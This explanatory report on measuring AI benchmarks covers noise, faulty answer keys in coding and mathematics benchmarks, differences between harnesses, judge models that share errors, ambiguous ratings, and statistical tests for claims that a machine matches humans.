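A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio is its signal, the difference between models' scores, divided by the noise in those scores. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had little noise, but models also scored close together on it. ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, separated models more widely, but its scores were noisy.

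Like reliability, the ratio compares the spread of the models with the size of the error. But the checkpoints all answer the same questions, so this noise doesn't include chance variation in which questions are in the benchmark. A benchmark can have one kind of noise without much of the other. Heineman and colleagues cite BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with low statistical variability but large changes between checkpoints.

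The researchers considered four measures of noise, adopted one, and tested how well the other three tracked it. They trained 20 models for this test, each with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| What varies | What the measure requires | R² with noise at the last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random starting values | Ten training runs | 0.82 |
| The order of the training data | Ten training runs | 0.86 |
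| The checkpoint, over the whole run | One run, with every checkpoint tested | 0.95 |
| The checkpoint, at the end of the run | One run, with the last few checkpoints tested | The measure adopted |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, so benchmarks that are noisy by one measure tend to be noisy by the others. This justifies comparing benchmarks with the measure that takes the least compute. But the four kinds of noise may still differ in size, so the variation between checkpoints could understate how much a score would change if someone trained the model again.

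To test whether the ratio is useful, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models (60 million to 750 million parameters) and the billion-parameter models agreed on which dataset was better. They call the share of pairs with agreement "decision accuracy", which is tau on a different scale. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, or 57% according to a table in the appendix. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

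A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't ensure that small models' results on a benchmark will predict which dataset is better for larger models. Among billion-parameter models, the reading test SQuAD had a ratio of 23.8, higher than ARC Easy's 21.0. Yet results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset for the larger models in only 59.7% of pairs on SQuAD, compared with 93.0% on ARC Easy. This may be because the best dataset for a small model isn't always the best for a large one, a problem that reducing noise can't fix.

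Noise was also related to the error in predicting a large model's score from a trend line fitted to smaller models. Across 30 benchmarks, variation in score between the last checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model accounted for 43% of the variation in this error. Heineman and colleagues point out that when a prediction misses by less than the model's score varies between checkpoints, its accuracy is partly luck. A 2% error is therefore more informative on a less noisy benchmark.

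One of their experiments separates noise in the reference, which is the ranking of the larger models, from noise in the candidate, which is the ranking of small models with 60 million parameters. On the average score over all 30 benchmarks, the two rankings agreed on 68.9% of pairs. Averaging scores over several checkpoints to reduce noise raised agreement to 69.5% when applied only to the larger models, 70.7% when applied only to the small models, and 71.3% when applied to both. As in Wei and Jia's machine translation data, noise in the reference explained very little of the disagreement, though this experiment covers only noise between checkpoints.

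Changing how the benchmark is scored made a much bigger difference. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68.3% to 95.3%. But the new score measures something slightly different, because a model gets little credit if it would write a correct program that differs from the given answer.

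### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio may help find bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That is weak evidence, because about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would be on both lists by chance. A wrong answer key is also a systematic error, so it can bias scores substantially without adding any noise.

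Some of the clearest evidence of such errors comes from coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

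The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a model tends to fail, and faulty problems are bound to be more common among those. Suppose 50 questions in a 1,000-question benchmark are faulty. If a model fails all of these and 10% of the sound ones, it fails 145 questions, of which 34% are faulty. A better model that fails all the faulty questions but only 2% of the sound ones fails 69, of which 72% are faulty. An audit of the better model's failures would therefore find about twice the share of faulty questions in the same benchmark.

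The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Those problems are clearly possible to pass, since o3 passed them consistently, but their tests may be too lenient. Auditing failures is much better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to separate the leading models. Some models also had help from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of these its reasoning showed that it knew about a parameter from the software's release notes. When a new coding benchmark disagrees with SWE-bench Verified about two strong models, the model that does better on SWE-bench Verified may do so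 because it remembers more of the original code.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731), and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate relies on the assumption that the 445 tasks the filter passed are sound, which neither review checked.

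Models can pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so such a model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes probably come from tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The faults therefore both raise and lower scores, and subtracting 30% from the total would not correct them.

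Expert-written benchmarks also contain errors. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (2026) published a corrected version of its advanced mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, so anyone who validated a shorter mathematics test against the old version would need to repeat the comparison with the new one.

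### The same model under different test conditions

Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score depends on how evaluators run the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, a model needs a harness, the software that passes information between it and the environment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

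The foundation published both figures on the same day, so the 37-point gap does not reflect progress over time, and it is too large to be sampling noise. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models because they can all use the standard harness. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with tools that suit it. Results from a new benchmark validated against ARC-AGI-3 could be consistent with one score but not the other.

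In Anand's data, the three prompt configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, and the models accounted for the rest. On the questions Anand had picked for separating systems well, the prompts accounted for none of the variance. A developer who compares a new benchmark with published MT-Bench scores therefore needs to know which prompts produced those scores.

Caching can also hide noise. Anand asked each judge model to score every answer three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were copies of earlier responses that the service had stored. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

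### Earlier models as references

Evaluators use earlier models as references in three ways. They check a new method against labels or answers from an earlier model, score new models by how often judges prefer their answers to those of a fixed earlier model, or require a new model to perform at least as well as its predecessor. All three uses become less dependable as models change.

| Use of the earlier model | Its developer updates it | Its developer retires it | Newer models overtake it |
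|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | New labels may follow a different standard from old ones | Nobody can label new items the same way | Its mistakes count against better models |
| Fixed opponent | Win rates change even if the challengers have not | Only its stored answers remain, so nobody can add questions | Win rates bunch up near 100% |
| Predecessor | The minimum score moves | Nobody can rerun it under new test conditions | Passing becomes too easy to be informative |

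For its mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, MT-Bench gives the judge reference answers written by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer models have since overtaken. Anand still used these answers in 2026 to help grade much newer systems. Replacing Anand's generic grading procedure with MT-Bench's reference answers, instructions and scoring scale raised the share of variance due to differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. The older procedure therefore separated the systems better, but this doesn't show that it ranks them correctly. If a GPT-4 reference answer is wrong, a judge that relies on it may penalise a newer model for a correct answer.

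Evaluators can guard against unannounced updates by recording the exact dated version of a model. It is unclear how many do so. In Anand's audit of published papers, an automated count found that 38.8% specified the judge's version, while a person who checked 30 papers by a more generous standard found that 73% did.

A fixed opponent becomes less useful as newer models pull ahead of it. Rating systems such as Elo, which came from chess, convert a lead of d points into a win rate:

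win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When a model is equal to its opponent, a 50-point improvement raises its win rate from 50% to 57.1%. When it is already 600 points ahead, the same improvement raises its win rate only from 96.9% to 97.7%. With 500 comparisons, the gain is about 3.2 standard errors in the first case and about 1.0 in the second. A real improvement that is easy to see against a close opponent would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise against a much weaker one.

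Anand's comparison used GPT-4o mini as the opponent, and win rates already ranged from 10% to 87%. Some of that range came from including models from 2023. Without them, the share of variance explained by differences between systems fell from 34% to 20% when the judges saw the new system's answer first, and from 28% to 18% when they saw it second. Replacing the opponent would make matches close again, but old and new win rates would be comparable only if evaluators ran some models against both opponents.

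The same problem affects rating scales that fix one model's score, as Artificial Analysis does with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the developer of such a model improved it without renaming it, the model's score would stay fixed and every other model would appear to get worse.

A single comparison between a new model and its predecessor can easily mislead, because an equally good successor will score lower about half the time. It will score lower more often if the developer released the predecessor because it had the best score among several versions, since the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. With a reliability of 0.50, a version that scored four points above the average of the others is probably only about two points better than them. An equally good successor taking a fresh test would then be expected to score two points below the predecessor's original score.

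Developers can allow for noise by accepting a successor that scores slightly lower, but small losses can accumulate. If each release may be up to two points worse than the one before, five releases could lose ten points without any of them failing the check. Comparing every release with the original model as well would catch this. But if the developer has retired the original, only its old scores remain, and a new harness or a corrected answer key can easily change a score by more than two points.

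## Errors that the reference and the new method share

The agreement ceiling holds only if the candidate's errors are unrelated to the reference's. When both make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as agreement, so a candidate can reach or exceed the ceiling without being accurate.

Suppose a reference gets 90 of 100 yes/no items right. With only two possible answers, two methods that are both wrong always agree, so the number of items they agree on is:

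agreement = 100 − reference's errors − candidate's errors + 2 × errors in common

| Candidate | Items it gets right | Errors in common | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the reference's | 90 | 1 | 82% |
| Shares half the reference's errors | 90 | 5 | 90% |
| Copies the reference | 90 | 10 | 100% |

The perfect candidate and a candidate that shares half the reference's errors get the same agreement score, and the copy scores higher than both. A candidate that makes all ten of the reference's errors and ten more of its own also agrees on 90% of the items, though it gets only 80% right. So a candidate that agrees with this reference on 90% of the items could have any accuracy from 80% to 100%.

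It can also penalise improvement. If a developer corrects one of the copy's ten errors, its agreement falls from 100% to 99%.

Agreement above 90% is a warning sign here, because it is possible only if the reference also makes more than half of the candidate's errors. But researchers rarely know how accurate their reference is. They usually estimate its accuracy from how well human raters agree, which overstates the raters' accuracy if the raters make the same errors.

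### How often models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from comparing models with each other, so it applies most directly when an earlier model produced the reference labels or answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

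This greatly reduces the value of a panel of judge models. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among its nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.51. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.6 in the first study and 4.9 in the second. In the first study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

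Some of these shared errors may be faults in the reference. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count that agreement as a shared mistake. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, because faulty keys account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

Noise in human ratings has a similar effect. In another test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They took each model's differences from a human rating and correlated them between models. Any error in the human rating is part of both models' differences. If the two models' errors and the human's error were unrelated and equally large, the differences would still correlate at 0.50. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies, so human error could account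 for much of it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looks for shared errors between judges of different designs. It compares three language models with Jev, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

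On scales with several levels, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels could produce this pattern. On one set of essays by language learners, however, noise is clearly not the main reason. Individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters on 51.4% of scores, while Jev and the three language models matched the human labels on only 13% to 30%. These judges usually gave lower scores than people did. They may not have known the raters' conventions, because they worked from the researchers' rubric, while the raters had the benchmark's own instructions. But another AI judge, Perplexity's Decider, which is similar to Jev, matched the human labels on 47% to 51% of scores for the same essays.

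Comparing agreement figures can suggest that judges share errors even when they agree well with people. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a test of whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct, two judge models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94, and three human annotators agreed with each other at about 0.87. If all five made unrelated errors, equally common on both kinds of answer, each judge should have reached about 0.96 with the human majority, but the two reached 0.857 and 0.868. Either the judges share errors or the annotators do, though the items may also differ in difficulty, since the annotators labelled 1,000 responses and the kappa between the judges covers more than 20,000.

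### Judges that cannot answer the question

Shared errors distort scores most directly when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Helm data and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, 55 of them among the judge's 80. Both are then wrong on 15 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on nine of these, the weaker model scores 64. A stronger model gets 90 right, 78 of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on eight questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on five, the stronger model scores 83. The measured gap between the two models is 19 points, while the true gap is 30. An exact copy of the judge would score 100 despite getting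 only 80 questions right.

Judges usually assess an answer without comparing it with their own, but they have much the same problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,200 model responses to difficult questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. In one test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect response to a question and had to pick the correct one. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts depended on whether the model could answer the question itself.

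| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A single agreement figure for all questions would depend on how many of them the judge could answer. A judge that does well in a validation study with easy questions may therefore fail on the hard questions that evaluators use to separate the best models.

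Giving the judge the expert's answer almost closes the gap, but the 0.83 may be slightly too high because the human annotators also saw that answer when they graded. Any mistake in it could mislead the judge and the annotators in the same way. The researchers had the reference answers checked, which makes this less likely.

Model-written references are riskier. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to 40 MT-Bench questions in mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They also gave five judges deliberately wrong references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa with the experts fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference from an unrelated question did not reduce kappa, which was 0.50.

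*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. This can be useful if the reference is wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge rightly overruled a faulty reference. But a judge that is wrong may repeat its mistake even when it is given the correct answer.

### Errors with a pattern

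Two methods can share errors without one copying the other if both have the same bias. Zhu (2026) measured such a bias in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. The reference had no errors because Zhu constructed the short answers to science questions and knew which of ten claims each one contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

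Two judges with this bias would both be wrong on the same claim about twice as often as two unbiased judges with the same overall error rate, even if nothing else connected their errors. The errors also clustered on particular claims. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, while the worst five would have had about 15 if the errors had been spread randomly. If a human grader found the same lines confusing, validating the judge against that grader would miss many of the judge's errors.

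*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that LLM judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. If researchers then validate such a judge against ratings from similar people, the inherited bias will count as accuracy.

A bias is much easier to notice when only the reference or only the new method has it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, an automated judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 72.0% according to the raters and 62.1% according to the judge. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. If the raters had been equally strict, agreement would have been higher and the strictness would have gone unnoticed.

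A systematic disagreement between two measures doesn't by itself show which is wrong. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the sentiment of the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 corporate earnings calls. The models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.85 on average, but their combined score correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure based on a dictionary of positive and negative words.

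The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the average of seven models that correlate at 0.85, so random disagreement between the models can't explain the low correlation with the dictionary. But all seven could still share a mistake, such as taking an executive's routine optimism for good news. The dictionary can also be wrong, because a word count can miss context. Or the two methods may measure different things that are both called sentiment. Boustanifar and Mansouri sensibly treat neither method as the truth.

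The models' results correlated at only 0.23 when the researchers gave them an explicit rule for counting specific details, such as names and dates. High agreement on one task is therefore no reason to assume that models will share errors on another.

Comparing one AI system with one person may not show what AI systems have in common. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human's review, about the same as the 25.8% that another human raised. By that measure, the AI reviewer resembled another human reviewer. But when the researchers compared pairs of reviewers, the overlap was 21.0% between two AI reviewers and only 3.1% between two humans.

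Reviewers' criticisms may overlap because several reviewers noticed the same real problem. But the scientists' comments also revealed 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews and not in the human ones, including a tendency to exaggerate minor problems. If one AI reviewer's criticisms were the reference for judging another's, some exaggerated objections would probably look like confirmed faults.

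### When more than one rating is defensible

Some disagreements involve no mistake on either side. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai law exam essay that three examiners marked at 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave the 1 did so because the essay left out the decisive section of the law. Three judge models noticed the same omission but penalized it less heavily, giving the essay between 5.5 and 6. The models look very accurate against the examiners' average of 5.3, although the closest mark any examiner gave was 7.

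Factual tasks can also have several right answers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked which versions of 997 papers a model could legitimately cite. It found that 134 of them, including 112 of the 250 on quantum computing, existed both as a preprint and as a published article. A reference that listed only the published version would count a correct citation of the preprint as an error.

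Giving a judge a single reference answer can cause the same problem. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with one acceptable answer. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference led the judge to flag more sentences that had nothing wrong with them. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

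In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but has to choose one. They call this choice a forced-choice rating, and the set of answers the rater considers reasonable a response set. For example, a comment might be toxic if the writer meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke. A rater who can't tell which would include both "toxic" and "not toxic" in the response set.

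Very different opinions can produce the same forced choices. Suppose that raters who accept both answers pick one by tossing a coin.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who accept only "toxic" | 60% | 20% |
| Raters who accept only "not toxic" | 40% | 0% |
| Raters who accept both | 0% | 80% |
| Raters who choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 60% | 60% |

Everyone considers "toxic" a reasonable rating for comment B, but only 60% do for comment A. Asking a thousand more raters to choose one answer would make the 60% more precise for both comments without revealing this difference, because a forced choice doesn't record whether a rater would also accept the other answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the instructions cover every case, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for raters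 who accept both answers.

This kind of disagreement can look like noise. A rater who finds both answers reasonable may pick "toxic" today and "not toxic" next month, which lowers test-retest agreement although neither answer was a mistake. Another rater may always pick "not toxic" when in doubt. That rater's answers are consistent, but they don't show that "toxic" would also have been reasonable.

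It can also lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that people accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for 20 of 100 comments, but always choose "not toxic" when they must pick one. Judge X also accepts both labels but chooses "toxic", while judge Y accepts only "not toxic". If both judges match people on 72 of the other 80 comments, standard validation gives X 72% agreement and Y 92%. Yet X, like people, accepts both labels for the 20 ambiguous comments, while Y misses the toxic reading every time. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would be much better off with X.

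Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by response sets but came seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by forced choice but was 30% less consistent with people's decisions.

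These results depend on an assumption about how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The researchers collected response sets from the models, but the existing human data contained only forced choices, so they tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour. The 31% therefore shows how badly standard validation can go wrong, not how badly it usually does. The rate varied a lot among the models. When judging whether summaries were fluent, some models would also have accepted the positive answer in about 10% of the cases where they chose the negative one, and others in 53%.

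Response sets are also not always the right target. Guerdan and colleagues want the judge's users to decide how to handle ambiguous cases, which makes sense for content moderation. But a company that wants to predict which of two answers customers will pick needs to know how people choose when they have to, so forced choices are the better reference there.

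## Who has to prove what when the reference is unreliable

A developer whose new method fails a comparison with human raters may reply that the raters would have failed it too. Toxicologists who want to replace animal tests make this argument most openly, but it applies just as well to judge models. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Researchers accept a new method only if its agreement with the reference exceeds a threshold.
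2. They count every disagreement against the new method.
3. The reference would miss the threshold if they compared it with a repetition of itself.
4. Nobody made the reference pass such a test before people began to rely on it.
5. The rule therefore asks more of the newcomer than of the reference, for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy.

### What a fixed threshold demands

Suppose a candidate method must reach a kappa of 0.70 against a single rater who gets 90% of pass/fail verdicts right. A second rater with the same accuracy would reach only 0.64, so they could not replace the first. A candidate that is right 95% of the time would pass with a kappa of 0.72, because a more accurate candidate can agree with the reference more than a second such rater does.

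The general formula is short if half the items deserve a pass and the errors are unrelated and equally common on good and bad items. With a as the candidate's accuracy and r as the reference's:

kappa = (2a − 1) × (2r − 1)

| Accuracy of the reference | Kappa between two such raters | Accuracy a candidate needs to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 88.9% |
| 92% | 0.71 | 91.7% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 93.8% |
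| 85% | 0.49 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.36 | Impossible: a perfect candidate reaches 0.60 |

A candidate compared with the 90% rater can make about six errors per 100 items and still pass, while the rater itself makes ten. If the rater is 95% accurate, the candidate can make eleven errors, while the rater makes five. A fixed threshold is therefore unfair to new methods when the reference is poor and generous to them when it is good.

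### How well the argument holds up

Many researchers don't use a fixed threshold. *EUDAIMONIA* and the alternative annotator test, for example, base the standard on how well people agree. Under either rule, a candidate as accurate as one rater has a fair chance of passing. It is unfair to choose a round number without first measuring how consistent the reference is.

Agreement figures count every disagreement against the candidate. On 1,000 items, the 95% candidate and the 90% rater disagree on 140. The candidate is right on 95 of these and the rater on 45, yet all 140 lower the candidate's score. Agreement figures can also favor a candidate that copies the reference's errors, because it gets credit for them.

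On some tasks, the reference would fail if it were tested against a repeat of itself. In the translation studies described below, raters' kappas with each other were mostly between 0.1 and 0.35, so the raters would fail almost any threshold. But the human raters in *MKA* agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. Even when the reference is noisy, a candidate may fail for other reasons. In Wei and Jia's data, noise explained only 0.3 of the 10.2 points of disagreement between BERTScore and people.

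Some, though not all, references came into use without much checking. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft tested one of these, the set of human translations that the WMT translation competition had published as its official reference for 2017. They suspected that its quality was poor and ordered new translations from professionals. Bilingual raters gave the new translations an average of 68.5 out of 100 and the official ones 62.1, a significant difference.

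The complaint that nobody validated the human reference makes little sense for some properties. If a company wants to know which answers its customers prefer, the customers' choices are what it is trying to predict. The complaint is stronger for exam marking or medical advice, where people can be wrong about the facts. Even there, if nobody tested the old method, that is a reason to test it now and doesn't excuse the new method from testing.

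The argument therefore supports adjusting the threshold to the reference's reliability, but evaluators still need to check why a candidate disagrees with the reference before excusing the disagreement.

### Reasons to ask more of the newcomer

An established method has a record of use that a new one lacks, and users of the new method don't yet know where it fails. In *New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology*, a paper on replacing animal tests, Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues (2023) concede that the animal-based system has "served us well" and given a high level of health protection.

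But a track record reflects the whole system, not just the test. Toxicologists usually divide the dose that animals tolerate by a safety factor before applying it to people. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison based on medicines whose harmful doses in people are known. Doses from rodent studies had to be divided by 100 or more to protect people for at least 95% of the medicines, so much of the protection came from the safety factor. For non-animal methods based on human biology, dividing by 10 was enough. This favors the newer methods, but they needed a smaller factor partly because they gave lower doses to begin with.

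Knowing a method's faults is an advantage only if people allow for them. According to Karmaus and colleagues, regulators do not typically account directly for the variability of animal studies when they set safe doses.

An established method may also have a record of comparable results, which a replacement would interrupt. This matters a great deal in chemical regulation, where decades of data and the legal criteria for classifying chemicals rest largely on animal tests. It matters less for human ratings of translations. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores from different rating campaigns are not on the same scale, so evaluators have to rate the older systems again whenever they add a new one.

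Another objection is that researchers can average out much of the noise. A rater who is 90% accurate would reach a kappa of 0.76 with the majority vote of three others and pass the threshold of 0.70, but would fail against any one of the three alone. Two extra raters per item are enough to remove the unfairness in this example. Averaging is a good answer where ratings are cheap, but a much worse one where each repetition requires another animal study or another week of an expert's time. It also never removes errors that all the raters share.

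It can be reasonable to demand more of a new safety test because wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it can do different amounts of harm. If accepting a lax test does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, then accepting a new test minimises expected harm only if the chance that it is good exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

However, requiring a high kappa is a poor way to enforce this. For example, suppose two tests are each run on 100 chemicals, half of them dangerous. One misses ten of the dangerous chemicals and raises no false alarms, while the other catches all 50 but also flags ten safe ones. Both have a kappa of 0.80 with the truth. A regulator worried about lax tests should set a separate limit on missed dangers, which only the second test might meet. Rejecting a good test can also cause harm. If the existing test misses ten dangerous chemicals and the new one would miss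 five, keeping the old one lets five more through.

### When noise helps the newcomer

An unreliable reference makes it easier to claim success under a different rule, one that treats "no significant difference" as parity. Suppose a model scores 70% on an exam and ten experts average 78%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the experts' average is 15 ÷ √10, or 4.7 points. If the model's score is exact, the 95% interval for its shortfall runs from −2.7 to 18.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and a developer using this rule can announce that the model matches experts.

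A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new method is not worse by more than a stated margin. With a margin of five points, the whole interval for the shortfall has to lie below five. Here it extends to 18.7, so the new method fails the test. Even the average shortfall, eight points, is larger than the margin.

| | Ten experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall of the model | 8 points | 8 points |
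| 95% interval | −2.7 to 18.7 | 5.0 to 11.0 |
| "No significant difference" means parity | Parity | No parity |
| Non-inferiority with a 5-point margin | Refused | Refused |

With 100 experts and the same averages, the difference is significant and the claim fails under both rules. The model is no worse than before, but the developer no longer benefits from a study too small to detect the difference.

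The "no significant difference" rule gives developers an incentive to run small studies. If a model's true shortfall is eight points, it would pass as equal to the experts about two thirds of the time with ten experts and almost never with 100. Non-inferiority tests reward larger studies instead, but a model exactly as good as the experts would pass only about one time in six with ten experts. It would need roughly 70 experts for an 80% chance of passing.

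The margin is a judgement about how much worse a new method can be and still be acceptable, and too wide a margin can make the test meaningless. With a margin of 20 points, the model in the example would have passed with only ten experts. Researchers therefore need to choose the margin before they see the results and justify it by what that drop in performance would mean in practice.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

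Hassan and colleagues claimed in 2018 that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowdworkers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. After at least 1,827 ratings per system, the best version of Microsoft's system averaged 69.0, compared with 68.5 for the new professional translations.

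Their own data show how this definition depends on sample size. They also tested translations that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. In two rounds, each with about 600 ratings per system, Microsoft's systems did not differ significantly from these corrected translations. When the researchers pooled three rounds, Microsoft's systems were significantly better. The pooled result may be less certain than it looks, because the rounds used the same sentences and nearly the same raters.

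But a small sample does not explain the main finding. The machine scored slightly higher than the professionals, and a rough calculation that treats the ratings as independent suggests that it was at most about one point worse on the 100-point scale, so it would probably have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of a few points. If the claim was wrong, the problem was what the ratings measured.

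Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations with professional translators instead of crowdworkers. The translators chose the better of two translations, one by a person and one by Microsoft's system. They judged both single sentences and whole articles, all originally written in Chinese. Some compared the translations with the Chinese text for accuracy, and others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

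| What the translators judged | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

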